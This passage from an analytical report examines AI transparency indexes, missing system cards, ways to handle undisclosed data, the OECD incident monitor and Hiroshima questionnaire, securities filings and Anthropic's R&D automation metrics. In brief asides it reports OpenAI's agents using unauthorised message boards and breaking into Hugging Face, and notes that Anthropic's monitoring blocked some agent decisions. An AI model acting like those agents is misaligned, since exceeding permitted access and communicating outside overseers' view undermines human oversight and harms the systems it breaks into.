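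The change in who wrote the reports also matters. All nine companies wrote their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025. Among the seven that wrote their own both times, the average fell by only one or two points. In 2025, company-written reports averaged 54 and team-written ones 25. Some of that gap arises because a company can include unpublished facts in its report, and some because companies that cooperate are more open anyway. Wan and colleagues separated the two effects by looking at six questions about things anyone can see, such as whether the model is free to download. Companies that wrote their own reports scored 4.6 out of 6, and the others scored 3.5. Writing a report couldn't have raised a company's score on these questions, so the companies that write them do seem to be more open, though by less than the gap in overall scores.

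The questions changed the most. Only nine of the 100 are the same as in 2024, while the team reworked 36 and added 55. Some questions became stricter, so the same disclosure could earn fewer points in 2025. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now it has to list the ones it specifically trained for.

When METR changed its tasks, it ran 14 old models on the new ones to link the two series of results. The index team couldn't easily do the same, because companies had written their 2024 reports to answer the old questions. The fairest comparison would have been an average over the nine unchanged questions, but Wan and colleagues give only examples from them.

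The scores are better evidence about particular companies than about the industry, because every company faced the same new questions in 2025. Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI lost 14, while IBM gained 31 and Amazon's score hardly changed. Stricter questions can't easily explain differences that large. The scores don't show, however, that AI companies in general became less open.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 questions as the first edition, but the team asked companies for reports instead of searching for public information. According to Wan and colleagues, companies responded by publishing new facts on an average of 16.6 questions each, which accounts for much of the improvement over the first edition. The gain was real because the facts became public, but it may have come from asking companies directly and not from any change in how open they wanted to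 be.

The share of contacted companies that agreed to file a report with the team fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which is the clearest sign of decline.

### Facts that companies stopped giving

The best evidence that companies withdrew disclosures comes from questions that some companies answered in 2024 but declined to answer, or answered less fully, in 2025. Wan and colleagues document several cases.

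| Company and fact | Answer in 2024 | Answer in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs, training compute | 6.00 × 10^23 FLOP | None |
| AI21 Labs, energy | 570,000–760,000 kWh | None |
| AI21 Labs, carbon emissions | 2–300 tonnes of CO2 equivalent | None |
| AI21 Labs, training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | None |
| OpenAI, computing provider | Microsoft Azure | None |
| Meta, training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s |

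AI21 Labs did not retract its 2024 answers, which were about an older model, Jurassic-2. But it did not provide the next data point in the series, and wrote instead that its computing providers have sustainability and carbon offset programmes. AI21 Labs still had the third-highest score in the index, so an assessor who tracked only total scores would have missed the omission.

Some of the lost figures were more useful than others. The top of the energy range was only a third above the bottom, which is precise enough for most purposes. The emissions range was close to useless because its top was 150 times its bottom, presumably because emissions depend so much on where the electricity came from. Meta's new answer is better than its old one for estimating training compute, because it gives the number of chips multiplied by time, which is the figure needed for that estimate. Wan and colleagues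 count it as a partial regression because it omits the number of chips.

Some companies explained why they withheld information. Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions with the same sentence about competitive advantage and intellectual property. Google argued more specifically that the number of operations, together with the parameter count, the architecture and a summary of the training data, could help competitors or attackers work out its methods. This is a reasonable objection to publishing all of those facts, but a much weaker one to publishing only the number of operations, or a range for it.

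### System cards that came late, short or not at all

A stocktake of safety practice would rely heavily on system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, apparently breaking promises it had made to the US government and at international summits. Google later published a short card. According to Fortune, a spokesperson said a fuller safety report would come "once per model family". OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, released around the same time, saying it was "not a frontier model".

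Under both explanations, the company decides which releases deserve a full report. The policy expert Kevin Bankston pointed out that Google's approach is risky because a model adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the original.

Google's reporting on its largest models then improved. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) is a separate document on severe risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The cards for its smaller models are less detailed. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a few limitations and refers readers to the previous version's card, *Gemini 3.5 Flash*, for more. That card refers them to the one for Gemini 3 Flash. A reader therefore has to open three documents to get the full list, a problem that an assessor who only counted cards would miss.

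Elon Musk's xAI, which now also calls itself SpaceXAI, has published system cards less regularly. It launched Grok 4 without one, as Nolan (2025) described in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. In April 2026 it published the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), which covers malicious use, loss of control and dangerous capabilities. In July it launched Grok 4.5 with no card and no safety benchmarks, according to the trade news site Forkast. It then published a card for Grok 4.6. The company's stated policy, on its *Trust & Safety* page, is to publish a detailed card for each frontier model.

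A stocktake that plotted a safety score from these cards would have values for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.6 but none for Grok 4.5, the version in between. Drawing a straight line across the gap would be harmless if the company had merely been in a hurry, but misleading if Grok 4.5 had done badly on the tests.

Some missing documents now also raise legal questions. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of not publishing risk assessments it had committed to for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

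### When the largest values go missing

Selective non-disclosure can do more than make safety results look too good. It can also make a growing industry appear to shrink.

Suppose five companies use 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 units of computing power, an average of 6.2. The next year every company doubles its use, raising the true average to 12.4, but the two largest stop reporting. The published average now covers only the other three, which use 2, 4 and 8 units, so it falls by about a quarter, to 4.7.

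A company's computing power may become more commercially sensitive as it grows. That would be enough to produce the bias in this example, even though nobody lied and the two largest companies may have had no bad motive.

IBM and Writer were the only companies in the 2025 index to disclose what it cost to build a model. IBM reported $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, and Writer reported $7–8 million for its own. The average disclosed cost is therefore about $9 million, although the leading models cost hundreds of millions. Wan and colleagues also find that the models Epoch AI estimates used the most computing come from the developers that disclose the least.

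The index doesn't suffer from this bias because it measures disclosure, so a company that discloses nothing should score zero. The bias arises when an assessor wants to know the quantity that the company hasn't disclosed.

### What to do about a gap

An assessor who must publish something for the second year of the example has several options.

| Treatment | Average for the second year | Assumption |
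|---|---|---|
| Leave out the silent companies | 4.7 | They resemble the others |
| Carry their last values forward | 7.6 | They haven't changed |
| Impute values from the others' growth | 12.4 | They grew at the same rate |
| Publish bounds | 6.0 to 18.8 | Each hidden value is between 8 and 40 |
| Break the series and compare only the three that still report | 4.7, up from 2.3 | None about the silent companies |
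| Name the silent companies | No figure | None |

Leaving the companies out is the worst choice, although it is what happens by default when somebody averages a column with empty cells.

Carrying the last value forward is reasonable for something that changes slowly, such as a company's written policy, and for a gap of one year. AI computing grows too quickly for this method, and after three years without a new disclosure, the carried-forward number would be largely out of date.

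Imputing a value means filling the gap with an estimate, here by assuming that the companies that withheld their figures grew as fast as the others. This gives exactly the right answer in the example, but only because all five companies doubled. If the two largest had instead stopped growing and withheld their figures to hide it, the true average would be 7.6 and the imputed one would be more than 60% too high. Imputation works best when the reason a number is missing is unrelated to its value, which an assessor can't assume here. Independent evidence about the company, such as Epoch AI's estimates from chips and electricity, is a much better basis for filling the gap.

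Bounds need weaker assumptions. If each hidden value is at least 8 and at most 40, the five companies' total is between 30 and 94, and the average is between 6.0 and 18.8. The previous year's average was 6.2, so the data don't prove growth. This range accurately reflects what the assessor knows and shows what evidence would help. The three companies that still report have 14 units in total, and the previous year's total was 31, so growth is certain if the other two have more than 17 together, or 8.5 each on average. If building permits or chip sales showed that each had at least 12, the lower bound on the average would be 7.6, and the assessor could state that computing power had grown without knowing by how much.

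The last reported values can sometimes provide that evidence. Companies seldom scrap recent AI chips, so it may be safe to assume that the two largest still have at least the 8 and 16 units they reported before. That also gives a minimum of 7.6. The arithmetic is the same as carrying the values forward, but the claim is weaker and more believable because the assessor presents the old numbers as a minimum, not an estimate. The assumption would be wrong if a company had rented its chips and let the contract end.

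Bounds are less helpful for safety results. Only four of the 13 companies in the 2025 index tested their models for risks before release and published the results on release. If all four had reported acceptable results, the share of all 13 with acceptable results would be somewhere between 31% and 100%. A better remedy is to make results harder to withhold. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standard reporting, would have evaluators explain any restriction on publication and how they deal with tests that nobody reported. It also mentions publishing a hash of a confidential test plan. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the contents, but it would no longer match if they were changed. A developer that later showed the plan to an auditor couldn't quietly drop the tests that went badly.

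Breaking the series is the right choice when the definition or the membership has changed so much that old and new values no longer measure the same thing, as happened with the index in 2025. In the worked example, the three companies that still report doubled their computing power, but they started with only 23% of the total, so their growth is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

For most indicators, an assessment should publish bounds, name the companies that didn't report, and give a like-for-like comparison of the ones that did. If it also publishes an imputed estimate, it should state the assumption behind the estimate and print it separately from the bounds, because people who see both together will mostly quote the single number.

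### Does naming a company change what it publishes?

In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Rishi Bommasani, who helped create the index, says the team hopes the first ranking will motivate companies "to improve their transparency".

All six companies with scores in every edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index improved between 2023 and 2024. The two lowest scorers improved most, with Amazon rising from 12 to 41 and AI21 Labs from 25 to at least 67. All six scores fell the following year. Amazon and AI21 Labs kept most of their gains, but Meta and OpenAI, the highest scorers of the six in 2023, fell below their 2023 scores.

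Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a high one. That would explain why Amazon moved up and why Meta and OpenAI didn't stay at the top. Other explanations are possible, since the lowest scorers also had the most points to gain, and 2024 was the first year in which companies could submit their own reports. The newcomers xAI and Midjourney, which came last in 2025, offer a better test. If low rankings push companies to disclose more, these two should score higher in the next edition. xAI's record with system cards since then is mixed.

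There is somewhat better evidence that companies disclose more when asked a precise question. At the end of 2024, 11 of 16 companies that had promised the White House to protect their models from theft had published nothing about how they were doing so. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed their security measures, and Wan and colleagues attribute the difference partly to new disclosures that the index prompted. The two groups of companies aren't the same, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Still, even Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information, answered this question.

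Refusing to take part currently has few consequences for a company. Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple all declined and received no score. xAI also filed no report, but the index team considered it too important to leave out and gave it a score of 14. Wan and colleagues name the companies that declined and list some of their reasons, such as a team that was too busy, but don't say which company gave which reason. A stocktake could prevent companies from avoiding a score this way by fixing its list of companies in advance and scoring every one of them, using public documents where a company won't cooperate.

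Legal requirements may affect what companies disclose more than public grades do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which also grades companies by name, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the EU approached. These companies had already been receiving public grades for some time, so the deadlines seem the more likely cause.

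An assessment should name the companies that don't report, even if naming them doesn't change their behaviour. Readers who see that the average fell from 6.2 to 4.7 will conclude that the industry is shrinking unless they also see that the two largest companies didn't report.

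## OECD.AI: government entries, news reports and company questionnaires

A company can ignore a questionnaire from university researchers with few consequences, but it may find a request from governments harder to refuse. The most prominent official collector of AI data is the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly wealthy countries. Its website, OECD.AI, has a database of government policies, a monitor of AI incidents and a collection of company reports on managing risk. The OECD observes very little of this itself and relies on governments for the policies, the press for the incidents and companies for the risk reports.

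### Governments describe their own policies

The policy database, now called the Policy Navigator, covers over 1,300 initiatives from more than 80 jurisdictions and international organisations, according to the OECD. Officials known as national contact points submit entries, and OECD analysts can edit them. Each entry shows when it was last updated.

The UN's scientific panel has its own entry, OECD's *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). A national contact point added it on 13 May 2026, more than eight months after the General Assembly created the panel, and an OECD analyst updated it four days later. Most trackers give less information about who added and updated an entry and when, although this record doesn't show what the analyst checked.

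Corrections to old entries depend on the same officials. In guidance from 2023, the OECD encourages contact points to correct wrong or outdated entries for their own country. But a government that has quietly dropped its predecessor's AI strategy has little reason to report this, so an assessor should treat an entry that has not been updated for years as unconfirmed.

A count of policies is weak evidence of their effect. Under the 2023 guidance, a data protection law or a quantum computing programme qualifies if it mentions AI, so a passing mention can add as much to a country's total as a binding law on AI. A government's total would fall if it merged five programmes into one stronger law. The count also depends on how many places the database covers. The older database, OECD's *National AI policies & strategies* (2021), held over 1,000 initiatives from 69 countries and territories and the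 EU. The number of initiatives has since risen by about 30% and the number of places by about 16%, so wider coverage could account for roughly half of the increase.

The entries also describe what governments intend. In the entry for the UN panel, the contact point promised "rigorous, independent scientific insight" before the panel had published its first report, and Tucker and colleagues later disputed the panel's independence. The database is most useful for finding which governments have a certain kind of law. An assessor would have to look elsewhere for budgets, enforcement and results.

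### How a news story becomes an AI incident

OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines the two terms the monitor uses. An *AI incident* occurs when the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human or other legally protected rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* could plausibly lead to such harm but hasn't yet.

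The news articles come from Event Registry, which processes over 150,000 a day and groups those about the same happening into "events". About 1,000 events a day concern AI. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles, and each event gets the most common label among its articles.

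Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a summary from three articles published by different outlets. The OECD does not independently verify the news reports. The software compares the summary with those already in the monitor and picks out the ten most similar. o3-mini then determines whether the new event belongs with any of them. OpenAI's models therefore help determine what counts as an incident, even when the story is about OpenAI. Nothing suggests that the results are biased in the company's favour, but the OECD could check by running a sample through a competitor's model.

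The public page of the OECD's monitor, *AIM*, listed about 15,642 incidents and hazards when its newest entry was dated 6 June 2026, and about 18,579 by 22 October. That is an increase of 2,937 in 138 days, or about 21 a day, but the methodology page gives the daily average as "around 10" in one place and 30 in another.

Some of the entries are plainly wrong or count the same story twice.

| News story | Label | Problem |
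|---|---|---|
| An AI-powered implant restores some sight to a blind patient in China | Incident | The model counted a benefit to health as a harm |
| AI finds flaws in PHP, software that runs about 70% of websites | Incident on 21 October, hazard on 22 October | One story has two entries and two labels |
| A cryptocurrency loses value after AI finds a flaw in it | Incident on 5 June and again on 6 June | One story has two entries |
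| A Korean province installs AI flood detectors | Hazard | The system is meant to prevent harm |
| Officials from the IMF and the OECD warn about job losses | Hazard | The story is a general warning, so the OECD's own comments added to its count |

The 16 newest entries on each of the two dates, 32 in all, covered 29 stories because three stories appeared twice. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to become a separate entry, but that can't explain these duplicates, whose dates are at most a day apart. Eleven of the 32 entries were hazards, so around a third of the total may be harms that haven't happened. This sample is too small to give a reliable error rate, but an assessor could get one with little effort by having people read a few hundred randomly chosen entries.

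### Why a rising total may reflect more coverage

Suppose AI causes 10,000 harms a year, and journalists report 10% of them in the first year and 15% in the second. Reported harms rise from 1,000 to 1,500, although the actual number of harms hasn't changed. In reality, harms have probably increased too, because far more people use AI than a few years ago, but a count of news stories can't separate more harm from more reporting.

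The OECD tries to correct for this by also showing incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI events in the news, and it reports that this percentage has fallen. The fall isn't evidence that AI has become safer, because more news about other AI topics, such as companies' share prices, would lower the percentage even if the number of incidents and hazards stayed the same. A better comparison would divide the number of harms by the amount of use, such as the distance driverless cars have travelled, but companies hold most of those figures.

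Between June and October, the OECD changed the description at the top of the monitor from a monitor of incidents "from public sources" to the more accurate "media discourse monitor". The OECD working paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, based on the same data, uses similarly careful wording. It sorts the reports into 14 themes and describes each theme's share of media coverage as increasing, intermittent or declining. A theme's share can decline because editors lose interest in it.

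Coverage is also uneven between countries. The monitor draws on "reputable international news outlets", which probably favours places where those outlets have reporters and languages their reporters can read. None of the 32 entries was located in Africa or South Asia. The press also notices some kinds of harm much more easily than others. A fake image of the singer Shakira endorsing a Colombian politician got an entry, but someone who loses a loan because of a faulty algorithm may never find out that AI was involved. Incidents inside AI companies are even harder to see. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May 2026, and a news monitor could not have included this until OpenAI disclosed it.

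Trends that span November 2024 need particular care because the OECD switched that month from older machine-learning methods to language models. It is relabelling earlier entries with the new method, so past totals may also change.

Stanford's AI Index gives a much smaller count, with 362 AI incidents for all of 2025. The OECD's monitor added that many entries about every 17 days in the summer of 2026. If a third of its entries were hazards, it added that many incidents about every four weeks. The periods differ, but a gap that large must come mostly from the rules for inclusion. A stocktake that switched from the AI Index to the OECD's monitor would therefore appear to show a sharp rise in harm.

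Using a second database wouldn't remove the press's influence either. According to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, political bias, conflicts of interest and readers' tastes can all affect which incidents the news covers. If both databases showed a rise in the same month, the most likely explanation might be that the same newspapers had become more interested in AI incidents. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech, told TIME that trends are hard to see in the AI Incident Database because it combines very different technologies without a comprehensive structure.

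The OECD plans to add court rulings, regulators' decisions and reports that people submit directly. These sources would add some cases that journalists miss, and so would the incident reports that some laws now require from developers.

### Who answers the Hiroshima questionnaire

In 2023, the G7 group of large advanced economies agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 actions for organisations that develop advanced AI, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the G7 then asked the OECD to find ways to monitor how organisations apply the code. The OECD launched a questionnaire in February 2025 and a revised version in May 2026.

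OECD's *Inside AI risk management* lists seven themes that the questions cover, including how an organisation evaluates risks, protects its information, handles incidents and labels AI-generated content. The first version had 39 mostly open questions. The revised version combines tick boxes with written explanations, separates developers from organisations that only use AI, and includes questions about AI agents.

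The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October 2026 and four more by 19 November.

| Country | Organisations that reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| France | Artefact, EuroAIGuard Conseil, Excelya, Jus Mundi, Karavela, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, RATP, Zaion |
| Japan | Cognisant, Fujitsu, Hitachi, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Rakuten, Ubie |
| United States | Anthropic, Felaris Global, Google (apparently), Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, SUHUL |
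| Canada | Cohere, League, OpenText, TELUS |
| South Korea | By My Side Labs, Fayston Preparatory School |
| Elsewhere | Criteo (Luxembourg), Data Privacy and AI (Germany), Infosys (India), MGOIT (Romania) |

Meta and xAI have not reported in either year. Amazon and the French developer Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, according to the OECD (2026). Only about 20 of these had filed by 19 November, and Amazon and Mistral were not among them. The others can still be included in the OECD's next analysis if their reports arrive by 15 January 2027.

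The number of participants rose from 25 in 2025 to 35, although nine of the 25 had not reported again. These included Amazon, SoftBank and AI21 Labs, which also stopped disclosing its training compute to the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, and no French organisation had taken part before. France held the G7 presidency in 2026 and the OECD launched the new version in Paris, so the increase may be due more to French recruitment than to a worldwide change in companies' attitudes.

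### What the OECD checks, and what the answers show

Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check that the reporting organisation is in an eligible place, has answered every question and has provided working links. They do not verify the report's contents, which the organisation itself attests are accurate. The OECD may ask for unpublished supporting information, and it may delist an organisation that gave inaccurate information or acted inconsistently with its report. The threat of delisting is weak if nobody checks the contents, because a journalist or whistleblower would usually have to expose the problem first.

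Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed outside analysis in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, based on 24 of the first-round reports. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described safety tests but rarely gave error rates or scores, and most didn't clearly separate current practices from plans. The reports are also hard to compare because they differ in scope: thirteen described practices across the whole organisation, ten combined these with details of specific models, and one focused on models.

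The reports also differed greatly in length. Bogen and colleagues list 60 pages for Microsoft, 30 for OpenAI and 10 for Anthropic. Length isn't a good measure of openness, because some companies answered by linking to documents they had already published. But a company can later edit or delete a linked page, so readers may not find the answer it originally gave.

Bogen and colleagues attribute part of the vagueness to the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. They recommend that reports include more numbers and state which parts an outsider has audited. (Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the analysis, and one of its authors now works for Amazon's cloud business. The paper discloses both facts.)

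The new tick boxes make it possible to count answers. According to the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, 26 of the 31 organisations in the October batch say they build or deploy AI agents. Twenty of the 26 report specific practices for identifying the risks, and eight describe assessments that cover the model and the tools, data and other systems an agent can reach.

An assessor shouldn't turn these answers into a claim that 77% of companies identify the risks of agents, because the organisations volunteered and a Korean school counts as much as OpenAI. A reported practice also may not work. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while these organisations were submitting their reports. Whatever OpenAI answered, governments could not have learned from a ticked box whether its safeguards would stop the next attack. The small number of companies that describe a thorough assessment,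 only eight, may be more informative than the 77%. Companies have every reason to mention such an assessment if they carry one out, so the практice appears to be uncommon even among volunteers.

### What official backing adds

The OECD's clearest contribution is a common vocabulary. If regulators in different countries adopt its definitions of "incident" and "hazard", an assessor can combine their records without first working out what each regulator meant by those terms. The OECD also has working contacts in dozens of governments, which a university team would struggle to build and maintain.

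Official backing also gives some continuity, because a G7 request is harder to abandon than one researcher's project. But the incident monitor has private support too, from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, and would need a new source of articles if Event Registry stopped supplying them. The questionnaire had a second round, but the questions changed, so an assessor can't directly compare the 2025 answers with those from 2026.

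Companies do not have to let the OECD inspect their models or internal records. The OECD's list of reports also covers only organisations that took part, so readers have to work out which leading developers are missing.

Membership also limits who can report. An organisation must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI, or another place that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China is none of these, so DeepSeek and Alibaba cannot take part. Bogen and colleagues count 13 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates, whose governments support the Hiroshima process but whose organisations were not eligible to report. The OECD could change its rules to admit organisations from those 13. A stocktake that included Chinese developers would probably need a body to which China belongs, such as the UN, to send out the questions.

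## Company figures given under legal duty

A company that gives a false answer in the voluntary Hiroshima questionnaire risks little more than removal from a list. It faces heavier consequences for wrong figures when a law requires it to report them or lets people sue over them. For example, Anthropic put its revenue in a securities filing in autumn 2026, while OpenAI's revenue figures still reached the public through statements and leaks.

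### Three revenue figures in five weeks

In early September 2026, OpenAI said it was on track to exceed $40 billion in annualised revenue, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). On 29 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that the figure was nearing $70 billion. On 8 October it was $50 billion, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026).

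The explanation lies mostly in how the two companies record sales through cloud companies. If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use Anthropic's models, Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales, so if the partner kept $30 of a $100 sale, OpenAI would record $70. Mills reports that both methods comply with US accounting rules, and that the $70 billion came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method for investors who wanted to compare the two.

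If that accounts for the whole gap, OpenAI's partners keep $20 billion a year. That would be 29% of their sales even if they made all $70 billion, and 57% if they made half. Such shares are possible if OpenAI treats its partners as resellers who pay it a royalty, but nobody can confirm this without the contracts. Some of the confusion may also have come from a forecast. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026). Investors who tried to convert one company's figure to the other's method concluded that they lacked the information to do it accurately, according to *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏”* (董), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

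A stocktake that added the two companies' revenue would therefore include the partners' cut for Anthropic but leave out much of it for OpenAI. If it also added the cloud companies' own AI revenue, it would count the cut for Anthropic's partners twice.

Annualised revenue is also a poor substitute for a year's actual sales. A company calculates it by scaling up sales from a recent period to a full year, for instance by multiplying one month's sales by twelve, so a fast-growing company's figure is well above what it has earned. 董 reports that OpenAI expected actual revenue of about $35 billion for 2026, half its annualised forecast for the end of the year. Anthropic's revenue for 2025 was about $4.6 billion, although it was quoting an annualised figure above $9 billion by then.

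### What Anthropic's filings added

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, known as a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft on 1 June. It made the document public on 26 October and amended it on 2 November to add third-quarter results.

The amendment gave revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million, after a second-quarter profit of $974 million, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). A few days earlier, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had quoted Bloomberg figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% "adjusted" operating margin. The revenue figures differ by only about 1%, but an 11% margin means a profit of about $1.8 billion, while the filed loss is a margin of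 minus 3%. Both margins could be correct, but only the filed one followed a standard definition. The adjustment probably explains much of the difference, since companies often leave out the cost of paying staff in shares.

Anthropic's earlier public statement about revenue was also fairly accurate. The company announced in July that annualised revenue had reached $65 billion, or $16.25 billion a quarter. The filed figure is about 5% higher, as one would expect if sales grew a little during the summer. The filing therefore did little to correct the revenue figure and was mainly useful for showing the costs.

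Those costs could also improve estimates of computing power, because a tracker could now start from an expense in a filing instead of a rival's memo to investors. Rijo reports $895.4 billion in computing commitments and about $5 billion for short-term computing in the third quarter. At $1.95 an hour, the price Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic paid in 2024, $5 billion would rent the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100 chips for the quarter. Short-term contracts probably cost more per hour, so the real number is likely lower.

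### Who answers for a false statement

The SEC doesn't guarantee that any of these numbers are accurate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed" and that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy. An outside accounting firm must audit the annual accounts, but US rules allow companies to file unaudited quarterly figures.

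Legal liability pushes companies to be accurate. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, if a registration statement contained a materially false or misleading statement when it took effect, people who buy the shares can sue the company, everyone who signed the document, the directors, the banks that underwrite the sale, and experts such as auditors for the parts they certified. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. The others can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives the banks and directors a strong reason to question the numbers before publication. Anyone who deliberately lies in the document can also face criminal charges.

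This protects an international assessor only indirectly. An assessor who relied on a false number has no claim, and a statement is material only if it would matter to a reasonable investor. Revenue clearly would, but the number of safety tests a company skipped might not.

The duty also covers only companies that sell securities to the public. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 became public because the journalist Ed Zitron obtained them and the *Financial Times* verified them. They showed revenue of $13.07 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. Because these figures were audited, they may be as accurate as those in a filing, but a stocktake can't rely on a journalist to obtain the next set.

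### Two measures of AI building AI

Governments may care more about how much of Anthropic's development work AI now does than about the company's profits, because automated research could speed up progress. Anthropic has published two figures on this. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported the first, which is in Anthropic's S-1 securities filing, the day after the filing appeared. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which the site labels as AI-generated, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of contributions to Anthropic's code in September. The second figure is 26%, the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads". Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that it is one of a set of measures Anthropic plans to publish regularly.

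The figures don't contradict each other. If an engineer decides what to build and reviews the program Claude writes, Claude has written the code but hasn't led the work.

| | Code written by Claude | Research and development led by Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Figure | Over 90% in September 2026 | 26% in August 2026 |
| Earlier figure | 80%, published in June 2026 | Under 1% in February 2026 |
| Where Anthropic published it | Securities filing | Post on its website |
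| Evidence | Records of contributions to its code | Work records, interpreted and rated by Claude |
| What an auditor would need | The code records and a definition of "written by Claude" | The work records, the list of tasks and the rating instructions |

Securities law didn't require Anthropic to publish the share of code that Claude writes, but by choosing to include it, Anthropic took on the same liability for that figure as for its revenue. An auditor with access to the code could recompute the share if Anthropic explained how it counts passages that Claude drafts and an engineer rewrites.

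Outsiders can't see Anthropic's code, but they can check whether its figures are consistent. 金融界 also reports that engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. If people wrote exactly 10% of that code, each engineer would be writing about 4.5 times as much by hand as an engineer's total daily output in 2024, which is hard to believe. For people to be writing no more than in 2024, Claude's share would have to be about 98%. That is consistent with "over 90%", so the true share is most likely well above 90%. Alternatively, the two figures may count different things.

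Neither figure measures how much faster the research goes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck as Claude wrote more, an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts limit it. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI reduces that to nothing, the other 60% still takes as long as before, so the engineer gets through 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7 times, as much work. A 2025 post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers at a company where AI wrote 90% of the code would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people produce a lot of low-value code with little effort. AI has improved since then, so the guess may now be too low, but for the same reason, 90% still doesn't imply a tenfold gain.

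The 26% is closer to what governments want to know, but it depends on many more judgements. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation on a scale devised by Epoch AI. Over 90% of the work was rated at least "AI collaborates", and none was rated fully autonomous. Readers could easily confuse the 90% figure with the one for code.

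A second copy of the same model may share the first one's mistakes. An auditor could have people rate a random sample of the tasks, or rerun the ratings with a competitor's model. The auditor would also need to know how Anthropic weighted the tasks, because 26% of tasks could be much more or less than 26% of the working time. The rise from under 1% in February needs particular care because Anthropic built the task list from July's work, which may have differed from February's.

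In May 2026, METR objected to a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence of how much AI was speeding up its R&D, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Publishing it would therefore help outsiders judge METR's conclusions, but it wouldn't settle how much AI is speeding up the work.

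The website post contains other useful details that no law required. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August. Anthropic also described how it divides its computing power between AI development and safety research. It calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises that outside evaluators working inside the company will monitor such measures. Until they do, an assessor has to choose between figures that carry legal liability and more relevant ones that do not.

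### What California and the EU require

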